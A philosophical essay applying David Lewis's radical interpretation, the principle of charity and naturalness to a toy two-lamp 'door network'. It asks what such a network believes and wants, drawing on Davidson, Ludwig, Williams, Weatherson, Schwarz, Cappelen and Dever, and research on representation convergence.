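In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig divides Davidson's charity into a Principle of Coherence, which has the interpreter find the subject largely rational, and a Principle of Correspondence. On the reading Ludwig thinks correct, Correspondence requires a speaker's beliefs about the surroundings to be largely true. Suppose someone moves the device to a house where the lamps usually mislead. The network still opens the door they point to, so Correspondence would favor the interpretation that it believes the lamps mislead and wants the empty door. Under Lewis's improved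 principle, the network can go on trusting the lamps until its evidence changes. Ludwig also doubts that Davidson can justify Correspondence, because his argument for it depends on the claim that any possible speaker could interpret any other. That argument would not cover the door network anyway, since the network doesn't speak.

Taken literally, the improved principle excludes almost nothing. It requires only that some single method lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from the network's evidence to its beliefs, and because the network's evidence always differs from ours, a method can treat the two cases differently. For example, the rule "trust lamps that have been right, unless you have only two inputs, in which case expect the opposite" produces both our beliefs and those that the reversed reading assigns to the network. One could combine our values with a love of following lamps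 in the same way. Lewis must therefore mean a method and values that we would recognize as reasonable, which brings in the presumptions he later called principles of humanity. These must also cover Karl's starting beliefs because, as Elliott notes, someone who starts out confident that the world is counterinductive will end up with strange beliefs even if he has the same evidence as us.

Lewis also allows for training, which can change the method and the values. He says we could build these effects into the principle if common sense told us exactly what they were, but otherwise we have to ignore them and apply the principle loosely. This is a small concession for Karl, who has a great deal in common with us apart from his upbringing, but training accounts for nearly everything a network does. Since Lewis keeps esoteric findings out of the principles, the interpreter may use every fact about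 this network's training but no scientific theory of what such training generally does to a subject's values.

### What counts as a network's evidence

An interpreter can't apply the improved principle without knowing what the subject's evidence is. A human being's evidence comes through the senses. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider how theories of metasemantics, which explain what gives words or states their content, would have to change for AI systems. For a theory like Davidson's, they suggest replacing perception with data input and action with data output, but this leaves open which data count as the network's evidence.

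Suppose an engineer trained the door network on 150 examples, with the coin behind each door 75 times.

| Which lamps pointed to the coin | Examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 80 |
| Only lamp a | 40 |
| Only lamp b | 20 |
| Neither | 10 |

Lamp a was correct in 120 of the 150 examples, or 4/5, and lamp b in 100, or 2/3. The lamps agreed in 90 examples, and the coin was where they pointed in 80 of those, or 8/9. They disagreed in the other 60, and lamp a was correct in 40 of those, or 2/3.

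If the training examples are the network's evidence, charity rules out the reversed reading. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple inductive method, starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely. After 120 successes in 150 trials for lamp a, it gives the next success a probability of 121/152, or about 0.80. For lamp b it gives 101/152, or about 0.66. To end up with the reversed reading's 1/5 for lamp a, a learner of this kind would have to begin as though it had already seen the lamp fail at least 450 times, which is unreasonable. Charity also rules out the reading on which the log-odds are h × ln 3, because it implies that the lamps are correct 9/10 and 3/4 of the time.

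This fixes the scale for the network's credences, but staying could still be worth anything from 2/3 to 8/9 with all four acts remaining best. Facts about values of h that the lamps never produce would narrow this range, though not to a single number. If the log-odds are h × ln 2, staying is worth 0.8. If the credence is instead 1/2 + h/8, staying is worth 0.75 and lamp a is correct 0.77 of the time. On the second reading, we would expect 116 successes in 150 examples instead of 120, which is close enough for a principle that requires only an approximate match.

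One difficulty with counting the training data as evidence is that the coin's position was never an input to the network. The training program compared the network's output with that position and adjusted the weights.

Second, gradient descent doesn't conditionalize. Conditionalizing on two facts gives the same result in either order. In the earlier example, training on input 3 with answer 3 raised a single weight from 0.5 to 0.95. Training it next on input 2 with answer 0 lowers it to 0.57. In the other order, the weight becomes 0.3 and then 0.93. Lewis thinks people only approximate conditionalization, so the mismatch may be tolerable, but it can be large.

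The third difficulty is that if training is evidence, the untrained network must already have been acting on its beliefs and desires, because Lewis's formula for fit covers every possible course of evidence, including none. The network's initial weights are usually random. They might have made h equal to −3a, so that the device opened the left-hand door whenever lamp a pointed right. If staying is worth 0.8 and the network has always wanted the coin, it must then have begun with a credence of at least 0.8 that lamp a was misleading. Charity counts against such starting beliefs. Different random weights would also have given the same network different starting beliefs, and it could have had no reason for the difference.

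The network carries nothing over from one forward pass to the next, so an interpreter might count only the current lamp settings as the network's evidence. The network then has no evidence about whether the lamps are reliable. Laplace's rule gives each lamp a 1/2 chance of being correct, so the credence in either door is 1/2 whatever the lamps show. The coin-seeking desires then fit the device's behavior only if staying is worth exactly 1/2, in which case all three acts tie on every input. An interpreter could instead presume that lamps usually point to the coin, but the network receives only +1 and −1, and the engineer chose +1 to stand for "right."

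This view is more plausible for a language model, which receives a long text as its input. If an engineer wrote all 150 examples into that text, they would be evidence on this view too, though the same examples would not be evidence if they had instead shaped the weights.

On a third view, training gives the network its prior credences, as evolution does for a person, and the lamps then supply its evidence. This avoids interpreting the random initial weights, just as we don't ask what an embryo expected. But it weakens charity's case against the reversed reading. We might explain a baby's fear of snakes by what happened to its ancestors, but we wouldn't say that the baby has their evidence. Likewise, the 150 examples explain why the network has weights of 2 and 1, but they don't show what it ought to believe about the lamps. To exclude the reversed reading, the interpreter must also presume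 that inborn expectations usually match the conditions that produced them. That presumption seems to be part of common sense about animals, though it is less firmly established than the rule that people should learn from experience.

The third view best describes what happens to the door network, since there is little reason to treat a set of random numbers as a subject that goes on to gather evidence. Charity constrains interpretation most under the first view, but an interpreter who chooses that view because it gives a definite answer has assumed what charity was supposed to determine.

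The choice also affects duplicates. Suppose another engineer guesses the weights 2 and 1 and types them into a new machine. The copy has the same activations and responds the same way to every input, but it has no training history. On the first view, the trained network ought to trust the lamps, but the copy has no reason to. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, accepts a similar result for people. On his account, an experience has the content that something red and round is present because its function is to be produced by such things, and it has that function because of facts such as evolutionary history. An exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance in a world with no other living things, would therefore have no experiences with that content and no reason to believe that anything red and round was there.

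### The circularity objection

Even after choosing what counts as evidence, the interpreter has to say what that evidence means to the subject. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that what Karla's evidence means to her is a fact about her mind, like her earlier beliefs, so an interpreter who starts from physical facts has neither. They add that knowing what her experiences feel like would not help, since the interpreter can represent her as conditionalizing only on their content. Pautz, whom Elliott quotes, argues that if Karl's evidence helps to determine his beliefs, his beliefs can't also determine his evidence without circularity, so something else, such as the causal connections between his experiences and the world, must first fix the contents of those experiences.

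Suppose, for example, that the door network's evidence is its training data, and the interpreter takes each record of a coin on the right to mean, for the network, that the coin was on the left, and vice versa. The network then has evidence that lamp a was wrong 120 times out of 150 and lamp b 100 times. By ordinary induction, it should conclude that they are correct about 1/5 and 1/3 of the time. This is the reversed reading again, with a reasonable inductive method. Charity excludes it only if something already rules out the backward contents.

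Elliott answers that the interpreter settles experiences, beliefs and desires together. This relies on Lewis's view that an experience has typical effects as well as typical causes. If round things usually cause a state, but the state doesn't go on to produce the beliefs and behavior we expect from someone who has seen a round thing, it is a worse candidate for the experience of something round. Elliott does not think this makes the theory empty, because sensory inputs and behavior constrain the whole pattern. He concedes that Lewis never gave a complete account of experience, and adds that no one else has either.

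Solving for everything at once does rule out some contents. When lamp a points right, the network's evidence must be something weaker than that the coin is on the right, such as that the lamp points right. Otherwise, when lamp a points right and lamp b points left, its evidence would be that the coin is on the right and also on the left. Conditionalizing on that contradiction is impossible, yet the device handles this input by staying put.

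The reply is less convincing for the backward training records, because the network behaves the same whichever way the interpreter reads them. Only their typical cause counts against the backward reading, since the training program recorded a coin on the right when there was one there. Elliott can appeal to that cause, because it is part of the role Lewis describes. But relying on causes alone is close to what Pautz thought the theory needed from the start, a causal rule that doesn't depend on beliefs. The effects help much more in Karl's case, because he acts on what he sees in thousands of ways.

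### The bubble puzzle

In *Representational Scepticism*, Williams (2016) grants the interpreter the knowledge that the circularity objection requires, namely the content of Karl's evidence and the options he chooses between, in actual and nearby possible situations. Williams then develops an argument, which Lewis sketched in 1984, that this knowledge is still not enough.

In his example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes in a box beyond his reach, at one end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. On the sensible interpretation, he believes that he lives in a normal world and would rather be rich there than poor. On the bubble interpretation, he believes that things behave normally within a bubble a few hundred miles across around him and erratically beyond it. He wants to be rich in a world like that and doesn't care about being rich in a normal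 one. Both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw. The interpreter can also explain his other choices in both ways, by pairing each normal world with a bubble world that matches it in everything Karl perceives and does.

Williams adds that Lewis's sketch works on only one theory of practical rationality and fails on causal decision theory, which Lewis himself accepted, though Williams thinks the argument can be extended to cope with such objections. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, not by what it would indicate. This difference does not affect the reversed reading of the door network. The coin is already in place when the lamps light up, and on that reading the network's credence about the coin depends on the lamps, not on its own act, so the two theories give the acts the same expected utilities.

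The door network also has a bubble reading, with the end of training as the edge of the bubble. On this reading, the network believes that the lamps were correct 4/5 and 2/3 of the time during training and expects them to be correct only 1/5 and 1/3 of the time afterward. It wanted the coin during training and now wants the empty door. Even if the engineer retrained it on every possible set of examples, the interpreter could preserve the reading's fit by swapping worlds that differ only in where the coins are after training, because no training record can reveal those positions.

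Charity excludes Karl's bubble interpretation because, by our inductive method, we expect the parts of the world we haven't seen to be like the parts we have. Our basic values also count against it, since no one we know wants money only on condition that distant places are in chaos. In 1984 Lewis responded by appealing to eligible contents, which would make such beliefs and desires poor candidates whatever the evidence.

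The door network's bubble reading is harder to dismiss than Karl's, because the end of training is a real change, while nothing special happens a few hundred miles from Karl. The training program stops correcting the network, the weights stop changing, and the inputs may come from somewhere new. People often expect things to work differently when they move from school to a workplace, and a reasonable inductive method allows for that. Even so, a subject needs a reason to expect the lamps to do exactly the opposite of what they did before, and the door network has no input that shows whether training is over. A network with such an input might behave differently after training, and the interpreter could then decide by fit whether the bubble reading is right.

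### Whether a network shares our basic values

None of this rules out the lamp-following reading, which is compatible with any credences, including 8/9 that the coin is behind the door that both lamps point to. On that reading, the network knows that the coin is probably there but doesn't care. No evidence about lamps or coins can count against it, because the lamp-following and coin-seeking readings differ only in what the network wants. To exclude the lamp-following reading, the interpreter has to presume that the network's basic values are like ours.

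Even this presumption doesn't directly imply that the network wants coins. Almost everyone who wants coins wants them to buy things, and under Lewis's principle we infer a subject's desires from the basic values we share with it and from its beliefs. The door network has no beliefs about shops, so even with our basic values it would have little reason to want the coin. Wanting to go where two lamps point seems odd, but so does wanting a metal disc that it can't spend.

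Lewis claims a solution only "within the limits of human possibility," and Elliott takes the shared values to be limited to humans too. The "we" in Lewis's principle means human beings, and Elliott has no doubt that Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires. Ludwig points out that in practice, even without Correspondence, we can judge what other people are likely to be thinking from what we know about our own psychology and from the fact that they have bodies like ours and live in similar surroundings. We can't rely on these similarities when we interpret a network.

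One argument for extending the presumption anyway is Lewis's point that we have no opinions to go by but our own. If we interpreted a network by values that nobody has, we would have no grounds for choosing them. This argument works better against a rival set of values than against having no presumption at all, since an interpreter could apply charity to the network's beliefs and leave its basic desires open.

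Cappelen and Dever offer another argument, based on the origins of AI systems. People design these systems to be useful, for example by telling ducks from geese or malignant tumors from benign ones. The systems therefore have abilities that we recognize, and Cappelen and Dever call them "fundamentally different, but not alien." This supports a presumption that a network sorts things in ways related to ours. It gives us little evidence about what the network wants, because a tool can serve someone's purpose without sharing it.

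Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have contents that we cannot express. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It picks out a crucial factor that it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system, and we may have no word or phrase for that factor. They also imagine a system that makes maps and keeps redesigning its methods until no human can read the maps. A system's use of English words would not show that its contents are familiar, because it might use those words to express something else.

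Their argument is about contents, not basic values, and at the time they thought the systems they knew had nothing like desires. But if a network does have desires, the argument bears on those too, since the network might want more of something we have no word for. Lewis could still represent this in U, which assigns numbers to possible worlds and doesn't require a word for what the preferred worlds have in common. The difficulty is in filling in Ao, which describes Karl's attitudes in our language. Charity would push the interpreter toward the nearest familiar desire, and the network would appear to want something a little different from what it does want.

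Cappelen and Dever propose that we deal with alien contents either by finding a content of our own that plays a similar role or by learning the system's content through using its categories ourselves. Either way, we first have to recognize that the familiar description may be wrong. They connect this with Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must not harm a human being. An engineer can't give a system that exact instruction if it has no concept of harm, so we need to know whether its contents are alien before we ask what it wants.

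An interpreter might replace our values with the network's training history. Suppose the training program gave the network 1 point for the coin, 0 for the empty door and 0.8 for staying. The interpreter could take these numbers as U, which would rule out the lamp-following reading and set the value of staying at 0.8.

Cappelen and Dever test unfamiliar theories of content by imagining someone who claims that the position of a pet rock's quartz crystals makes the rock say that it is snowing. Such a theory has to explain why the crystals should determine content at all. This proposal does much better, since training history explains why the device opens the doors it does. But the exact number of points for staying, 0.8, made no difference to which acts were best. If staying had earned 0.7, the best possible network would still have stayed whenever the lamps disagreed and opened the door they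 pointed to whenever they agreed.

Common sense also distinguishes what people want from what the process that formed them favored. Natural selection favored people who had many children, yet plenty of people don't want any. Defining a network's desires as whatever its training rewarded introduces a new concept of desire. Engineers may find it useful, but Lewis would say it changes the subject. He would allow only the weaker claim that training can change basic values.

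Charity therefore constrains a network's beliefs more than its desires. If the training data count as evidence, they give the network a reason to trust the lamps, and it would be hard to make sense of a subject that never learned from its evidence. Nothing comparable gives it a reason to want a coin. Elliott stresses that, for Lewis, common sense may have no definite implications for rare or unusual cases, because it exists to explain and predict ordinary life. The basic values of a device with two inputs may be such a case.

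### Whether charity would flatter a network

Lewis quotes Davidson's hope of finding Karl "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good." Applying this hope to a network could make its intentions look better than they are. Suppose a trapped person replaces the coin behind one of the doors, and everything else about the door network stays the same, including its weights. If the network shares our values, it wants to rescue the person. An interpreter who assumes this would attribute compassion to the same network that seemed merely greedy when there was a coin.

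Lewis has a reason to reject this result, because he is concerned with beliefs that are in the head. If desires are in the head too, two identical networks of the same kind, with the same typical causal roles, should have the same desires. The C and U that describe the network that finds coins should also describe the network that finds people. At most, both networks could want to reach whatever the lamps tend to point to, and that desire is neither greedy nor kind.

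For a network with more inputs, fit can also show that an interpretation is too flattering. Suppose an engineer adds a camera that shows which door the person is behind, but the network ignores it, so h is still 2a + b. If both lamps point right and the camera shows the person on the left, the device goes right. A network that wanted to rescue the person and trusted the camera would go left. Lewis's formula covers this case even if the camera never contradicts the lamps in practice. An interpreter who had watched the device only while the lamps and camera agreed would miss this evidence against the rescue interpretation.

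The interpreter could defend the rescue interpretation by saying that the network distrusts the camera. But if the camera was correct in all 150 training examples, and those examples are the network's evidence, a reasonable subject would trust it. The network must then be either unreasonable about the camera or uninterested in the person, so charity toward its beliefs conflicts with charity toward its desires. If the engineer never switched the camera on during training, the network had no reason to trust it, and the rescue interpretation still fits.

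On Lewis's theory, an interpretation is correct if it fits after every possible course of evidence and best satisfies the other constraints, so charity could not be hiding a secret indifference to the person in the second case. That is reasonable for a human being, whose basic values we have good grounds to think are like ours. But for the network, only the presumption that it shares our values favors compassion over indifference, and nothing in its weights, behavior or training supports that presumption.

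## Excluding gerrymandered contents

Charity hardly constrained the door network's basic desires, because an interpreter had no grounds for presuming that a device with two inputs shares our values. Lewis's principles of humanity also include a presumption, independent of shared values, that some contents are better candidates than others for anyone's beliefs and desires, and that gerrymandered ones are the worst. This presumption rests on a distinction among properties that Lewis drew in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*.

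### Natural and gerrymandered properties

In that paper, a property is any class of things, actual or merely possible. The donkeys form one such class, and so do the things that are either golden or wooden. Any two things are both members of infinitely many classes, so sharing a property in this sense doesn't make them alike. Lewis therefore singles out a minority of *natural* properties, which make the things that have them resemble one another and help determine what those things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Unit charge is perfectly natural, being metallic is less so, and most properties are hardly natural at all.

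Nelson Goodman's invented color *grue* has very little naturalness, in Lewis's sense. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who believes that all emeralds are green expects those not examined before that date to be green, while someone who believes that all emeralds are grue expects them to be blue.

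Fit with a person's evidence and behavior can't always settle whether she believes that all emeralds are green or that all are grue. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson shows this by having the interpreter pair each world where all emeralds are green with the nearest world where all are grue, and exchange their credences and utilities. Paired worlds must agree in the person's evidence and behavior, so Weatherson uses a version of grue that differs from green only in stones that neither she nor anyone she talks to could have come across. After the swap, she is as confident that all emeralds are grue as she was that they are green, and every act keeps its expected utility.

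Lewis's example of a gerrymandered desire is a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Someone who believes she was born on a Tuesday would act the same way on this desire as on an ordinary desire for a long life. If she learned that she was born on a Monday, the two desires would lead her to act differently. But the interpreter could also attribute to her a strange belief, such as that people born on a Monday live for an even number of weeks if they look after their health, and then the gerrymandered desire would still lead her to look after her health.

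Excluding the craving for a saucer of mud, Lewis's example of an unintelligible desire, requires a different limit. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines Mary, who orders mushroom soup. She may want soup, or she may want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering soup will get her one. Mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup, so a ban on gerrymandered contents allows both interpretations. The craving for mud violates the limit that Lewis set on basic desires in *Reduction of Mind*, while the desire about Mondays violates his limit on contents. His remaining limit concerns a person's *inductive bias*, meaning which hypotheses she finds credible before any evidence.

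### A door network that switches in 2030

The door network's counterpart to grue is the *switching* reading, which is the coin-seeking reading until the end of 2029 and the reversed reading from then on. It resembles the network's bubble reading, but it changes on a date instead of at the end of training. Staying is always worth 0.75.

The network has no clock, so it can't detect whether the date has passed, but this reading doesn't require it to. Each act has the same expected utility under the coin-seeking reading as under the reversed one, so going right after two right-pointing lamps has expected utility 8/9 whether or not it is already 2030. The date-dependent reading fits on all four inputs, and it would fit with any other date.

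An interpreter can also let only the belief or only the desire switch. If the belief switches and the desire for the coin stays, going right after two right-pointing lamps is worth 8/9 before the date and 1/9 after it. This reading fits only if C assigns a credence of at least 23/28, about 0.82, to its still being before 2030. The numbers are the same if the desire switches and the belief stays. Both readings fit when that credence is high enough, so the interpreter can ask what excludes each one.

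The belief has thinkable content. Someone who knew that an electrician was going to cross the wires on New Year's Day 2030 would believe exactly this, but the network has no such reason to believe it. Assuming that training ended before 2030, its 150 training examples don't count against the belief either, because they are just as probable if the lamps will go wrong later as if they won't. Conditionalizing on them doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, so only inductive bias excludes this half.

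No evidence could justify the switching desire in the same way. A person might come to prefer the empty door in 2030 because the government was about to withdraw the coins, but that preference would come from a steady desire for things worth having. On the switching reading, the date is part of the basic desire itself. This half falls to eligibility. (Lewis doesn't always keep the two apart. In *New Work* he treats the bias toward green over grue as itself a case of eligible content.)

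Eligibility applies to objects as well. Lewis contrasts his cat Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of changing matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. Density and chemistry change abruptly at Bruce's boundary but not at the chunk's. For the same reason, the coin-shaped parcel of air just above the coin is a poor candidate for what the network wants to reach.

The presumption does little to exclude the readings that have caused most of the trouble. Wanting the coin, wanting the empty door and wanting to go where both lamps point are all natural enough. A single "not" seems unlikely to decide whether a network seeks coins or avoids them. One might still argue that the empty door, being the door without the coin, is less natural by one negation, since Lewis leaves *not golden* off his list of genuine universals.

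A gerrymandered interpretation can also be the right one for a subject. Lewis's example is Saul Kripke's *quaddition*, which agrees with addition for small numbers and gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. Someone who does sums intends to add by default, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". To intend to quadd, she must do or think something that makes the ordinary interpretation fit badly. If an engineer gave the door network a clock and found that it opened the opposite door whenever the clock read 2030 or later, the coin-seeking reading with steady beliefs would no longer fit, but the reading on which only the belief switches would fit.

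### How much work naturalness does

Commentators disagree about how much of this Lewis needs. Stalnaker presents naturalness as a separate constraint on a language, under which an interpretation is admissible only if it assigns more or less natural properties to the predicates. He thinks the metaphysical commitment is modest, since only an extreme nominalist would deny that some ways of grouping things are more artificial than others.

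Lewis's letters support the view that he took the constraint seriously. In *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019) quote a letter from 2001, the year he died, in which he claims that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires *reference magnetism*, the doctrine that natural properties are better candidates for words to refer to. They were answering Schwarz, who argued in *Against Magnetism* (2013) that there is no evidence Lewis ever held this doctrine about the meanings of words. Schwarz replied in *Lewis on magnetism* that the letters had not convinced him. Most of this dispute is about words, so it doesn't affect a network without language. Both sides accept that Lewis put some naturalness constraint on the contents of thought.

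Weatherson argues that naturalness affects content through rationality. It affects which beliefs are reasonable, and charity favors interpretations that attribute reasonable beliefs. He also doubts that one kind of naturalness can fill every role Lewis gave it. Some properties matter in metaphysics because they make for resemblance and figure in laws. Others matter in epistemology because we can reasonably *project* them, which means generalizing from observed cases to unobserved ones without first having evidence that this is safe. Colors are easy to project but matter little to the laws of physics. Being an electron matters a great deal to those laws, but Weatherson suspects that only someone who already knows this could reasonably generalize from one electron to the next.

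Weatherson's best argument uses Lewis's own view that the content of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to herself. Someone who believes that all emeralds are green ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where they are. Everything in such a world has that property, so sharing it doesn't make things resemble each other. The corresponding property for grue is no worse in this respect. If charity favors green, it must be because the belief about green takes less evidence to justify. This seems right for beliefs, and it correctly treats the first half of the switching reading as a matter of evidence. But basic desires don't need evidence, so his account needs a further standard for the second half.

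Schwarz thinks Lewis could drop naturalness without much damage. The presumption that people want roughly the usual things already excludes strange desires that might fit Mary's evidence and behavior, such as a desire for a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. That desire is even more unusual than a desire for mud. Schwarz adds that Lewis left fundamental physics to discover the natural properties, and he doubts that common sense makes physics the final authority on what we believe and want. Elliott likewise counts naturalness as one factor among several and calls it mostly a distraction.

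Schwarz's argument is hard to resist when applied to people, because everyone knows roughly what other people want. But we have no comparable common-sense knowledge of what door networks want. Interpreting a network therefore relies more on a general presumption against gerrymandered contents than interpreting Karl does, and it matters more whose standard of naturalness the interpreter uses.

### Natural for whom

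One standard of naturalness comes from physics. In a 1983 letter that Janssen-Lauret and MacBride quote, Lewis accepted that a property might be more or less natural according to how easily one could define it from perfectly natural ones, though he had no theory of simple definitions. Drobňák (2017) describes the usual version of this idea, on which naturalness depends on the length of a definition in fundamental terms. By that measure, a coin is very complicated to define, because the definition would have to mention minting and money. A voltage on one of the door network's output wires would be far simpler to define. This standard therefore seems to favor interpreting the network as wanting something about its own wiring, and the same would go for Karl and his neurons. Lewis can reply that eligibility is only one consideration to balance against others, but on this standard it would still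 favor the wrong interpretation.

Another possibility, which Weatherson mentions, is to tie naturalness to how humans in fact generalize. Lewis dismissed a subjective standard as circular because our privileging some properties is itself a thought, which needs determinate content before it can privilege anything. Schwarz thinks Lewis dismissed it too quickly. The circularity is a serious problem if we are explaining how human thoughts get their content, but it is less serious for a network, since the interpreter's thoughts already have theirs. However, this standard makes the network's contents depend on human psychology.

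Image classifiers show how much that could distort an interpretation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues very slightly altered ordinary photographs of ten kinds of thing so that a trained network put each one in a randomly chosen class, then relabeled each photograph with that class. To a person, most of the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. They trained a new network on only these photographs, and it classified about 63% of normal photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. The alterations must therefore contain faint patterns that people can't see but that are real clues to what normal photographs show.

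An interpreter who relies on human naturalness would say that such a network, when shown the altered dog, mistakenly believes it is looking at a cat. One could also say that it correctly believes the picture has the fine texture typical of cat photographs. That content looks gerrymandered to us because stating it would require listing thousands of pixel values. But the texture is correlated with cats, and a network can generalize from it successfully, so the content isn't like grue.

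The remaining standard is how easily the network itself can represent a property, measured by the number of units or the amount of training needed to compute it. Lewis rejected the idea that properties become natural by featuring in our thoughts, because we would have to interpret those thoughts first. Counting units requires no prior interpretation, but it makes eligibility depend on the thinker, whereas Lewis treated it as a feature of the content.

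| Reading of the door network | Natural in physics | Natural for us | Easy for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeking | Poor: coins are hard to define | Good | Poor: no input shows the coin |
| Reversed | Poor, with a negation added | Fairly good | Poor, for the same reason |
| Lamp-following | Better: no mention of coins | Fairly good | Good: h tracks both lamps |
| Switching in 2030 | Worst | Bad | Worst: no input shows the coin or the date |

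All three standards rank the switching reading last, but they rank the coin-seeking and lamp-following readings differently. The network's own standard ranks the lamp-following reading higher because any system can always compute what it detects directly more easily than the distant thing it detects. The same standard applied to Karl would give him beliefs about patterns of light on his retinas instead of beliefs about rabbits.

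### Whether networks converge

The choice of standard would matter less if networks tended to develop the same representations as one another and as us. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed something close to this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggesting that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

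In one test, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. For each pair, they found which other pictures a vision network treated as most similar to the picture and which other captions a language model treated as most similar to the caption, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks. However, the scores only reached about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference.

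Later tests of whether neural networks converge on similar representations have had mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matching examples, which would hardly be possible if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations have no real similarity. When they corrected for this by shuffling the data to find the score expected by chance, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbors remained.

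Agreement about neighbors is some evidence that networks sort the world in similar ways, but it is too coarse to settle what their contents are. Two networks could group the same photographs together, one by shape and the other by texture. Networks could also all come to rely on textures that people don't see, and so share a standard of naturalness that isn't ours. None of these tests concerns desires.

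Listing what a single network represents is also difficult. Researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, few of them active at once. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained such autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features, the runs shared only about 30%. If the features were the network's natural properties, they shouldn't depend so much on the autoencoder's starting weights.

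### Description length

Some writers on AI replace naturalness with *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs a given item. A gerrymandered desire takes more bits to write than a plain one, so this measure could rank desires without any metaphysics of properties.

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project applies it to brains, assuming unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain. On Ku's account, the correct interpretation is the decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses its behavior best and best satisfies the principle of charity. Compression alone can't find the right interpretation of the door network. The network's whole behavior is one of 81 possible functions, so writing it down as a list takes only 6.3 bits. Any algorithm that mentions a coin, two doors and the reliability of two lamps will almost certainly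 take more, so the shortest description of the network includes no beliefs or desires. Karl's behavior would fill an enormous list, so describing it in terms of beliefs and desires might well take less space. Matching causal structure helps a little with the door network, because nothing in the bare list corresponds to h.

Under Vanessa Kosoy's definition of a program's utility function, a candidate scores higher if its description is shorter and if a smaller share of randomly chosen policies would do at least as well by it as the program does. The utility function that is zero everywhere gets no credit on the second criterion, because every policy does equally well by it.

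An interpreter can adapt this to the door network by giving each reading its own C and choosing policies at random from the 81 functions. On the coin-seeking reading, only the network's actual function does best, so the reading gets a credit of log₂ 81, or 6.3 bits. The reversed and switching readings get the same credit. On the lamp-following reading, all acts are equally good when the lamps disagree, so nine functions tie for best and the credit is log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. The interpreter would still prefer the lamp-following reading if its description is more than 3.2 bits shorter than the coin-seeking one, which is likely because the lamp-following description needs no figures for the lamps' reliability.

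A switching reading has to specify the date of the switch, which takes about 15 bits for one day in a century, so each such reading gets less than 1/30,000 of the weight of a similar reading without a date. This is enough to exclude switching readings if the interpreter needs only the best reading. But if the weights are meant as probabilities, the roughly 36,500 such readings together weigh as much as one undated reading, before counting the bits needed to describe the switch.

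All these figures depend on the language in which the interpreter writes the descriptions. Suppose a language has a basic word, "prize", for the door with the coin until the end of 2029 and the empty door afterward. In that language, "wants the prize" is short, but "wants the coin" needs a date and a switch of doors. Goodman made the same point about grue. In discussing laws of nature in *New Work*, Lewis noted that a theory of any complexity becomes a single short axiom if one invents a predicate for it. He concluded that one has to measure simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties.

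The usual reply is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. Any general-purpose programming language can translate any other with a program of fixed length, so with enough data the difference becomes negligible. This works when hypotheses make different predictions about the data. But the coin-seeking and switching readings predict exactly the same behavior, however much the interpreter collects. The difference between them is only the length of the instruction for the swap, a handful of bits that never grows, and a change of language can reverse it. (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related result, that simplicity doesn't separate an agent's way of planning from its rewards.)

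An interpreter who uses description length still has to choose whether to measure it in the vocabulary of physics, ours or the network's. Lewis would test the rule by whether people recognize it as something they have always believed about one another. They wouldn't recognize a count of bits, but they might well agree that nobody should attribute a convoluted desire where a plain one will do, and by "plain" they would mean plain in their own words.

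## Which system is interpreted, and which kind it belongs to

So far the interpreter has treated the door network as if it were the only one ever made. Lewis (1983) came to think this was the wrong way to treat Karl, and says in a postscript to *Radical Interpretation* in *Philosophical Papers* that he had stated his problem in "an unduly individualistic way". We could interpret Karl by himself if he were unique, but he is human, so we should ask what his inner states typically do in human beings. He has the attitudes that go with those states in humans generally, even if the states work oddly in him.

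### The defective calculator and the madman

Lewis's least controversial example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states, S, counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the causal role S plays in 58Cs generally. Suppose one 58C has a factory fault, so that it can still get into S, but S plays a different role in it. If we had only this calculator to go by, we would have no reason to link S with that number. Lewis thinks we would still say, rightly, that the faulty calculator has 6099241494 in register 17 when it is in S.

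Lewis had already argued for a similar view of pain in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). He imagines a madman, a human being whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no wish to stop it. He also imagines a Martian who reacts to injury as we do, but whose pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet. As *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004) explains, a theory leaves out the madman if it equates pain with whatever state plays the pain role in the sufferer, and leaves out the Martian if it equates pain with the state that plays that role in us.

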